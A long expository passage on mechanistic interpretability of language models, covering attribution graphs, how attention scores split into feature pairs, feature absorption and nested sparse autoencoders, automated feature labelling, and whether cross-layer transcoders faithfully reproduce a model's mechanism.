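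That still leaves about 50 million connections for a single layer. In a random sample, nearly half of all the weights improved predictions on average, so most of what remains can't be dismissed as noise. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of all the weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the benefit, although this estimate doesn't account for possible interactions when many weights are removed at once. They suspect that the units are the problem, and that the model might have far fewer connections if researchers described it in terms of, say, languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens.

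## Why attention and suppressed features are hard to trace

An attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given and shows only active features. These choices make the graph computable, but some answers depend mainly on where the model attended, or on a feature that stayed inactive. A graph of such an answer can be accurate and still omit the step researchers most want to understand.

### Copied words and skipped reasoning

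When a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and then continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" next. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this prompt, strong edges run from "Sally" features at the name's first occurrence to the "Sally" logit. These edges show that the model predicted the name because it had appeared earlier, but they don't explain why it predicted "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad", which had also appeared earlier.

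Researchers already had a better explanation for much simpler models. Transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers can use two heads to continue a repeated sequence, a behaviour known as induction. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also contains the information that "Aunt" came before it. At the second "Aunt", an induction head in the second layer has a query that matches positions preceded by "Aunt", so it attends to "Sally" and copies the name. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graph could be seen as a step back from this older work.

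The same gap is harder to fill by guessing when the model answers a multiple-choice question. When asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but omits the step where the model recognizes 1945 as the right year. The researchers searched by hand and found three features that fire on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features mattered, but the researchers mostly had to guess how the model used them.

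### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A head's attention score for two positions is the dot product of a query and a key. Both are linear functions of the residual stream, so the score can be written as x · Wy, where x is the stream at the querying position, y is the stream at the position it might attend to, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. If features with strengths fᵢ and directions dᵢ make up x, and features with strengths gⱼ and directions dⱼ make up y, then

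score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢ · W dⱼ) + terms for constants and errors.

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an "Aunt" feature has strength 2 at the second "Aunt". "Sally" has a "first name" feature of strength 3 and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature of strength 2. If the fixed factor is 0.2 for the pair with "first name" and 0.8 for the pair with "name of an aunt or uncle", the terms are 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2 and 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 3.2, which add up to a score of 4.4.

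The number of terms in an attention score grows with the square of the number of active features. If 100 features are active at each position, an ordinary edge list gives a target 100 possible sources at any one position, but the attention score between two positions has 10,000 pairs of features. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, counting each token with itself, so a single head has 2.1 million terms.

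A large score also doesn't guarantee much attention, because a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If the only other position has a score of 0, a score of 4.4 gives "Sally" 99% of the attention. If the other position also scores 4.4, "Sally" gets 50%, even though none of the terms in its own score have changed. Liu and Deng point out that keys compete for a query's attention, but queries don't compete for a key. Explaining why a head attended to one token may therefore require explaining why the others scored lower.

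### What the pairs revealed

In 2024, Ge and colleagues interpreted some important attention scores this way. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) built the idea into attribution graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They also recorded how much each head contributed to each edge, because explaining a head's attention is of little use without knowing what effect the head had.

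That record is difficult to compute when two features are many layers apart. At each layer in between, information can pass through any head or skip them all. With 12 heads per layer and five layers, there are 13⁵, or 371,293, possible routes, before counting the positions along the way. Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. But with this method, edges through MLP layers again depended on which neurons were active, a problem that transcoders had removed.

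In the "Aunt Sally" example, a small set of attention heads carried the name "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores combined a general preference for names with a preference for names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by matching "first name" features at "Sally" with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." at the previous position. This is broadly induction, but the heads matched partly on a category, which the textbook account, based on matching tokens, leaves out.

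The researchers then suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of these heads' attention scores. The name was still available to copy, but the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to intervene on about 3–10% of all heads, possibly because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

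One head can also use several matches at once. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model continues the second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features matched features for the token after "Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms between the two kinds of feature were small, so the two matches contributed independently to the head's attention to "Sue".

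For the World War II question, the scores showed that certain heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features in any context, and do so more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing those features on option B and activating them on A or C, and the results supported the proposed mechanism. This explained how the model selects the option it has marked as correct. They could not trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

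In another example, the missing information was which attention head the model used. When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model says "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it says "No". Tracing back from the two answers led to different features, one for plausible properties and one for discordant statements. Both received input from fairly similar features on "banana", so the graph didn't clearly show why one fired and not the other.

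The difference was in which heads carried the edges. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, while discordance heads attended to it when the colour didn't. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly on "18+5=23?". Features for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacted with the feature for "5", and the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum. The model may therefore use different circuits to check an answer and to produce one.

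These are a few chosen cases, and the method cannot automatically identify the negative terms that kept a head from attending elsewhere. It also leaves out information about position, although if a prompt mentioned several aunts, the model would presumably have to find the most recent one.

### One behaviour spread over many heads

Analysing attention scores one head at a time assumes that a head is a sensible unit to study. If several heads share a behaviour, and each also does other things, the feature pairs found in one head may be incomplete or misleading. This possibility is called attention superposition, by analogy with the superposition of features across neurons.

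In *Progress on Attention*, an informal report of preliminary work, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues studied an 18-layer model. They trained 100,000 features that could each move information using any combination of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. Attention behaviours also seemed to span layers. A sparse autoencoder trained jointly on two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders.

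These features use the original heads' attention patterns, so they show what information moves where but not why. To explain the patterns, Jermyn and colleagues tried pairing each query-side feature with just one key-side feature, which would end the quadratic growth. Some results were easy to interpret, such as induction on surnames or on words for spatial directions. But roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the patterns accurately with only a few active features.

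They had also tried to replace whole attention layers with wider, simpler ones, but made limited progress. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) made more progress in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, using a replacement called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). It does for an attention layer roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP layer. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces each layer's 12 heads with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active at any position. In Llama 3.1 8B, it replaces each layer's 32 heads with about 32,000, of which 128 are active. Each small head writes along a single direction, and together they are trained to match the original layer's output.

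About a quarter of the small heads corresponded to behaviour spread over several original heads. One small head in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you", and two original heads in the same layer share this work almost equally. In Llama, three small heads fetch the first number in the prompt "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three. These overlapping rules resemble the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition.

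However, groups of small heads share the same query and key matrices, 64 heads to a group in Pythia, because giving each head its own simpler matrices hurt accuracy. It is therefore doubtful that their attention can be understood one head at a time. Early attempts to find small heads that work together across layers, as the two heads in induction do, also failed. And since small heads are trained to reproduce the layer's output, a small head could produce the right output while attending to different positions from the original.

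Researchers can still use these replacements in complete graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that the OpenMOSS research group combined Lorsa with transcoders. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, now generates such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. For each attention node, users can see the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its score.

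*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes the more drastic approach of training the model further so that its own attention becomes sparse. In GPT-2, this left several heads almost inactive and made the circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences much simpler. But the simpler circuit belongs to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

### Explaining attention without learned features

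Two methods from February 2026 avoid replacements and work with the model's own queries and keys. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start from a standard factorisation of a head's matrix W, the singular value decomposition. It rewrites the score as

score = Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y),

where uₖ and vₖ are fixed directions and σₖ is a fixed number. Each query-side direction now interacts with only one key-side direction, so there are no more terms than the head has dimensions (64 in Pythia-160M). The method, ACC++, splits x and y into the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers and considers what each output contributes along each direction. It ranks these contributions by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax, and removes the largest ones until the weight falls below a threshold. A contribution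 therefore counts only if it helps one position compete with the others. Repeating this for the earlier heads produces a graph.

The table gives results for the "Mary and John" task. A contribution counts as interpretable if an automatically written description of it fits the texts where the contribution is strongest significantly better than it fits random texts.

| Model | Edges, earlier version of the method | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable contributions |
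|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The graphs are much smaller, but fewer than a third of the contributions in the largest model pass even a lenient test of interpretability. The directions in a factorisation are chosen for mathematical convenience, so they may not mean anything. However, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that attention scores in Pythia generally come to depend on fewer terms of such a factorisation during training, which is some evidence that the directions are not arbitrary.

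The contributions showed differences that a list of heads would not. When Franco and colleagues traced the task in several languages, the model reused many of the same components, but what they passed to one another was often specific to the language. However, the nodes in these graphs are whole heads and MLP layers, so the graphs don't show what an MLP layer computed.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property they expect a head to use. In Llama 3.1 8B, they studied heads that pick out list items in a requested category, such as fruits. They averaged the products of query and key entries separately for items inside and outside the category, then subtracted one average from the other. For each of five categories, the difference reduced to one query direction and one key direction. Swapping two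 items' components in the space of the five key directions moved much but not all of the attention from one item to the other, such as from a fruit to an animal.

Researchers also gave the model lists of statements such as "the jam is in box Z" and asked where the jam was. Some attention heads found the box partly by its place in the list, which took two or three dimensions, and partly by the word "jam", which took nine or ten. Changing both components shifted most of the attention to another box. Part of the attention score came from neither component, and the method can't identify that remainder because researchers have to specify a property before they can look for it.

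### Recognising Michael Jordan

Even a complete account of attention would leave out features whose inactivity matters. Lindsey and colleagues' best example is the circuit that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person or responds that it doesn't know.

Michael Batkin is an invented name. When asked in the usual chat format which sport he plays, the model apologised that it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", the kind of plausible guess that training on ordinary text rewards. Later training had apparently added something that prevents such guesses.

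In the graph for the apology, features for sport promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features receive input directly from features that fire on almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so they seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further, and these name features also appear to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

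When asked about Michael Jordan's sport, the model answers "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate features for known people and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features. An example with invented numbers shows why an ordinary graph would miss this inhibition.

| Input to a "can't answer" feature | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format | 4 | 4 |
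| Unfamiliar name | 2 | 0 |
| Known person or answer | 0 | −6 |
| Total | 6 | −2 |
| Strength after the ReLU | 6 | 0 |

A feature with a strength of zero has no effect on anything later, so the graph leaves it out, along with the inhibition that brought it to zero. A graph for the answer "Basketball" would show how Jordan leads to basketball, but not why the model answered at all.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they inhibited the same features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal strengths.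 The circuit is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

It does suggest how some made-up answers arise. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the study, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Several known-person and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-person and known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. So a familiar name may have activated these features even though the model didn't have the answer, leading it to guess.

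Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used SAEs to find similar features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B, and showed that they affect whether the model answers or declines. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that transcoder features for known entities in that model are spread over layers 4 to 10.

### Finding features that are off

Lindsey and colleagues could examine the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt because they had already seen them active on the Batkin prompt. As a general strategy, Ameisen and colleagues recommend running two prompts that differ in one respect and studying every feature active on at least one of them. This narrows tens of millions of inactive features to a manageable number.

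The drawback is that someone has to choose the second prompt. One of the main advantages of attribution graphs is that researchers can trace an answer without first guessing how the model reached it, which is how they discovered the planned rhymes. Comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts reveals features that depend on whether the name is familiar, but someone who didn't suspect that familiarity mattered would have had no reason to make up the name Batkin. The comparison also misses any suppressed feature that is off on both prompts.

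Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search that would need less guesswork, in which researchers ablate active features one at a time and record which inactive features switch on. In the table, removing the inhibition of −6 would raise the total from −2 to 4 and switch on the "can't answer" feature. But if two separate sources each supplied −6, removing either one would only raise the total from −8 to −2, and the search would miss the feature.

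## How features are named and grouped

Each node in a newly computed attribution graph is only a numbered feature with a strength. People chose the names in the Dallas graph, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", after examining the features and deciding which ones belonged together. An explanation of the graph in words depends on these decisions as much as on the edges.

### How a feature gets its label

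Ameisen and colleagues label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph. Many features in early layers respond to one word or a few related words, so the texts are usually enough to label them. Many in late layers promote particular tokens and get labels of the form "say X". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label. The researchers sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

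In one example, an 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the invented acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word activate others that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" for "Digital" and "say _A" for "Analytics". These activate a "say DAG" group and also directly raise the logit of "DAG".

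Three features are active on the word "Digital". Each responds to "digital" in different capitalisations and contexts, so careful descriptions of them would differ. But for this prompt it only matters that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues merged them into one supernode. In a text where the capitalisation or context of "digital" affected the next word, merging the features could hide the explanation for that word.

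The researchers have no fixed rule for merging features. They group features that respond to similar texts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically, using either decoder vectors or the edges of the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

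A supernode's label may not describe how its features behave on other prompts. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the Michael Jordan group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. The researchers kept it because it was active on the name and relevant to the answer. This is reasonable for explaining one prompt, but a reader who finds the same feature in another graph can't assume that it represents Michael Jordan there.

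### Features that are too narrow

Researchers need supernodes partly because learned features are often narrower than the concepts in an explanation. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one, as happened with base64. Splitting can be harmless. For example, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Both are easy to recognise, and for some purposes having both is more useful than having a single feature.

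Splitting is more of a problem for "say X" features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and features from larger CLTs seemed less general than those from smaller ones.

The narrower features may still be meaningful, since "during" is used in different kinds of sentence. But they can cause two graphs to contain different nodes even where the model does the same thing, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism generalises. A supernode called "say 'during'" hides this difficulty, because the features in it can change from one prompt to the next. A smaller CLT might give broader features, but would also capture less of the model's computation.

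### Features with holes

Feature absorption is harder to notice. A feature seems to stand for a general concept but stays off in certain cases because narrower features activate instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The inputs that activate it most strongly would all be American cities, so a person would probably label it "U.S. cities" and miss the exceptions.

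Chanin and colleagues studied absorption by having Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word. One SAE feature in an early layer seemed to mean "starts with S", but it was off for the word "short", while a feature for that specific word was on. The "short" feature's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the general feature's did, but the "short" feature was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that information.

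To find out whether the model used this information, they ablated the "short" feature. This reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model did use the general property for this word, even though the "starts with S" feature was inactive.

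The sparsity penalty encourages absorption whenever one property implies another. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activity is p for other words starting with S, and p + c for "short". One dictionary could have separate features with directions p and c. Another could give the "short" feature the combined direction p + c, whose length is √2, or about 1.41. Under the penalty described earlier, which multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's direction, the costs are:

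| Word | Separate features | Absorbed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S | λ | λ |
| "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty. An SAE encoder can easily make the general feature respond to p but not to p + c. If the feature's detecting vector is p − c, its dot product is 1 with p and 0 with p + c.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with synthetic data. When four features fired independently, a small SAE recovered all of them. When one fired only if another did, the SAE's version of the more general feature stayed off whenever the specific one fired, though the SAE still recovered the other two. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the problem,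 since it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and a single other feature clearly dominates.

A circuit graph may therefore lack a node for a step that the model performed. A graph of the spelling task could connect "short" directly to the letter S, as if the model had memorised the spelling, even though it used a general property. In principle, absorption could also produce a direct edge like the one from Dallas to Austin.

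### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a way to keep general and specific features in one dictionary. Their method, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts the features in order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activity without help from the rest. Leaving out an auxiliary term, the loss is

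Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features only. For Gemma 2 2B, they used 65,536 features, and m took five values, starting at 2,048.

Suppose the "starts with S" feature is among the first 2,048 features and the "short" feature is not. If the "starts with S" feature stayed off for the word "short", the smallest dictionary would lose the information that the word starts with S, and its error would rise, so the feature has to stay on. This protection applies only between features in different nested groups. Two features in the same group could still absorb each other's cases.

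Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAE with a standard one, with 40 active features per token in both.

| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activity explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train, but it was also better at isolating single concepts. Most of its scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often got worse. These results are good evidence that absorption comes largely from the training objective and not from the language model. However, most of the evidence comes from automatic measures, and Bussmann and colleagues say that the features' usefulness for manual analysis still needs testing.

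*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs tend to be at or near the top on several benchmarks, but points out that nothing guarantees the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level. Results for SAEs also may not carry over to the transcoders used in attribution graphs. In a 2025 review of circuit research by five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors listed nested CLTs as an open question, along with whether feature grouping could be automated.

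### Mistakes in labelling addition features

Even a feature at the right level can get the wrong label. Addition is a good place to check, because the plots of all 10,000 sums show exactly which ones activate each feature. When Ameisen and colleagues compared these plots with their labels, which were based on text samples, they found many mistakes in the labels.

For example, they had mistaken the _6 + _9 lookup feature for one that represents sums ending in 5. That label fitted the text samples, where a number ending in 5 often came next, but it described the result of the step instead of the inputs that triggered it. With the wrong label, the graph would have seemed to skip the lookup step and go straight from single numbers to their sum.

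The researchers also had trouble telling apart features that respond to approximate sizes on different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few numbers because those numbers were common in the text. They expect labelling to be much harder for, say, dozens of slightly different refusal features.

### Three ways to automate the work

Since 2025, researchers have tried to automate the labelling and grouping, with methods that rely on quite different evidence.

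Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, test each feature on new prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar prompts about them. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role based on where it is most active. In the Dallas prompt, one feature was most active on "is". In the new prompts it was also most active on "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so the rules labelled it "Say (capital)" rather than as a detector of the word "is". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

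Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, released in April 2026, group units by what they do in the graph. They used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, though the method also works with learned features. For each unit, they estimate how much every earlier token contributes to its activity, and how much the unit contributes to each likely next token. If a is the similarity of two units' inputs and b the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero, the combined score on a prompt is

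2ab / (a + b).

For a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, this gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but have different effects therefore usually end up in different groups. A person has to choose the number of groups, a clustering algorithm forms them, and language models then write the descriptions.

The simplest method is from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes groups, assigns the remaining features to them, and revises the result. This costs a few cents for a graph of about 80 nodes, and about 60 cents for one of 585. But the method doesn't give the model the graph's edges or each feature's layer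 and position.

### Checking labels by prediction

A label should let someone predict a feature's activity without having seen it. Arora and colleagues gave language models descriptions of eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. The models then predicted how much each token contributed to a group's activity and how much the group contributed to each possible next token. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual values.

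| Description written by | Inputs | Effects on the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.779 | 0.648 |
| Language model | 0.774 | 0.812 |

The language model's descriptions scored as well as the expert's on inputs and better on effects. However, the model had 20 attempts at each description, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. The comparison also involved only one expert and one circuit.

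Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model was given a list of text samples, half of which activated a group, and had to pick out that half. It was right 82% of the time for the human-made groups and 83% for the automatic ones, compared with 55% for random groups. In the other test, it had to find the one feature description out of ten that belonged to a group. It scored 93% on the automatic groups and 67% on the human-made ones.

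The second result doesn't show that the automatic groups are better explanations, because the method groups features with similar descriptions and the test gives such groups higher scores. People may group features by their role in the graph, as with "Digital", even if their descriptions have less in common. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure, even though the right labels are clearest in arithmetic.

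The researchers treat the output as a source of hypotheses. As a trial, they labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten for review, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contained groups of features about rivers. The text hadn't mentioned water, but when they let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The river features may have been part of a plan, but the researchers would need an intervention to confirm it.

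### Checking labels by steering

Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic groups with human ones by using both for swaps like the earlier one from Texas to California. They tried to make Gemma 2 2B answer "Austin" to questions about the 49 other states. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups for the Dallas prompt and for 38 with the human groups. It never worked with random features. Both comparisons used automatic groups for the other states because only the Dallas graph had human annotations.

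They then tested all pairs of states and three other kinds of question.

| Question | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a work's painter | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly pick out useful features, since the random sets had the same size and the same distribution over layers. But a swap counted as a success if any combination of groups worked at any strength tried. Some combinations included features that directly promote the new answer. Amplifying "Say (Austin)" can make the model say "Austin" without showing how it normally finds a capital. The low score for painters is also hard to interpret, because the labels, the graphs or the CLT could be at fault.

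Patel and colleagues tested the intermediate step more directly. Their method found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the right answer more likely. This confirms that the group affects the answer, but a group with a few wrongly included features or a slightly wrong name could pass the same test.

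The results of steering can also contradict a label. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that led Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful advice in 28% of its answers, telling a hurried user to take five leftover pills at once. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the figure to 88%, as the label would suggest. Switching off another group, "medication safety deflection", should have had a similar effect, but it reduced harmful advice to zero. So did switching off "urgent medication reminders", which the researchers think was responsible for following instructions in general.

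## Whether the traced circuit is the model's own mechanism

Even a perfectly labelled graph describes the replacement model, not the original. A replacement can match the original's activity (the vectors that the MLP layers add to the residual stream), its outputs (the next token or its probability), or the internal steps that produce those outputs. Ameisen and colleagues call this last kind of match mechanistic faithfulness. A graph explains the original model only if the steps match, and a match in activity or outputs doesn't guarantee that.

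Reconstructing a model's activity more accurately doesn't always reproduce its outputs more closely. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* reports an experiment in which removing one term from the training loss left the reconstructed activity very accurate but made the outputs diverge further from the original model's. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and trained a small correction. This matched the original model's outputs more closely than transcoders did, but reconstructed its activity less accurately.

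### Two networks that give the same answers

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a tiny network by hand, so that they knew its steps exactly. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. Its output should be 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise. The first layer compares the pairs:

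e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they match, both are 0. The same goes for c and d with g and h. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

Only four of the 16 possible inputs should give 1, so a network could also memorise those four and answer in a single step, for example with

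i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3).

The two networks agree on all 16 inputs, but other tests can tell them apart.

| Test | Two-step network | Memorising network |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, with e set to 0 | 0 | 1 (nothing reads e) |
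| a = 2, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers can detect the difference only by changing an internal value or trying an input outside the usual range. If scored only on ordinary inputs, the memorising network would look like a perfect copy.

### What the fidelity scores measure

Ameisen and colleagues reported several scores for their CLTs. All but one of the figures below are for the 18-layer model.

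| Score | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | MLP outputs and the CLT's imitation of them | about 11.5% (21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Top-token match | The most likely next token in the original and the replacement | 50% of selected prompts |
| Rank correlation | A feature's influence on another in the graph, and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 |
| Response to a change, one layer later | The resulting changes in the original and the local replacement model | cosine similarity of about 0.8 |

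Reconstruction error measures only how closely the CLT matches the original model's activity. It is the size of the CLT's errors relative to the MLP outputs, averaged over layers, when the features take their input from the original model's residual stream.

The top-token match compares outputs, and it is a harsher test because the CLT replaces all the MLP layers at once, so errors compound and one large error can change the answer. The prompts were also fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The match would probably be higher on ordinary text.

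The choice of prompts can strongly affect this score. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. The paper concludes that poor transcoders can't be the reason it found no circuits of a certain kind in this model. That conclusion is too strong, because the replacement can produce the same outputs as the original through different steps.

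The other two scores in the table do involve the internal steps. For the rank correlation, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how much later features changed. A correlation of 0.72 means that features with more influence in the graph usually had larger effects in the original model. This correlation compares only the order of the effects and ignores their sign, so it doesn't show whether the graph predicts their size or direction.

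The last score measures how closely the shifts in activity match when the same change is made in the original model and in the local replacement model. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, even the best rescaling of one shift leaves 36% of the other's squared size unexplained, close to the measured error of about 40%.

The discrepancies compounded over later layers, as the direction of the shifts became gradually less accurate and their size could become badly wrong. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they reproduced activity and outputs better. So improving the usual scores doesn't necessarily make a CLT more faithful. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes go wrong partly because the local replacement model keeps the divisors in layer normalisation fixed.

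### What error nodes hide

The local replacement model's output exactly matches the original's because researchers add back whatever the CLT missed. The match would be just as exact if no feature were active and the graph contained only tokens, error nodes and the output, so it is no evidence about the features.

Error nodes prevented Ameisen and colleagues from tracing how the model refused the scrambled request for password-stealing software. This didn't surprise them, since the request looks very different from typical prompts. But people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text on purpose, so the method may be least informative about some of the prompts that matter most to safety researchers.

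The replacement score measures how much of a graph avoids this problem. It is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the invented graph for "Austin", the two tokens have influences of 0.725 and 0.125, so the score is 0.85. On one real prompt, the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* reports scores of about 0.8 for CLTs of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. It also reports that training a CLT to maximise this score directly gave unstable results.

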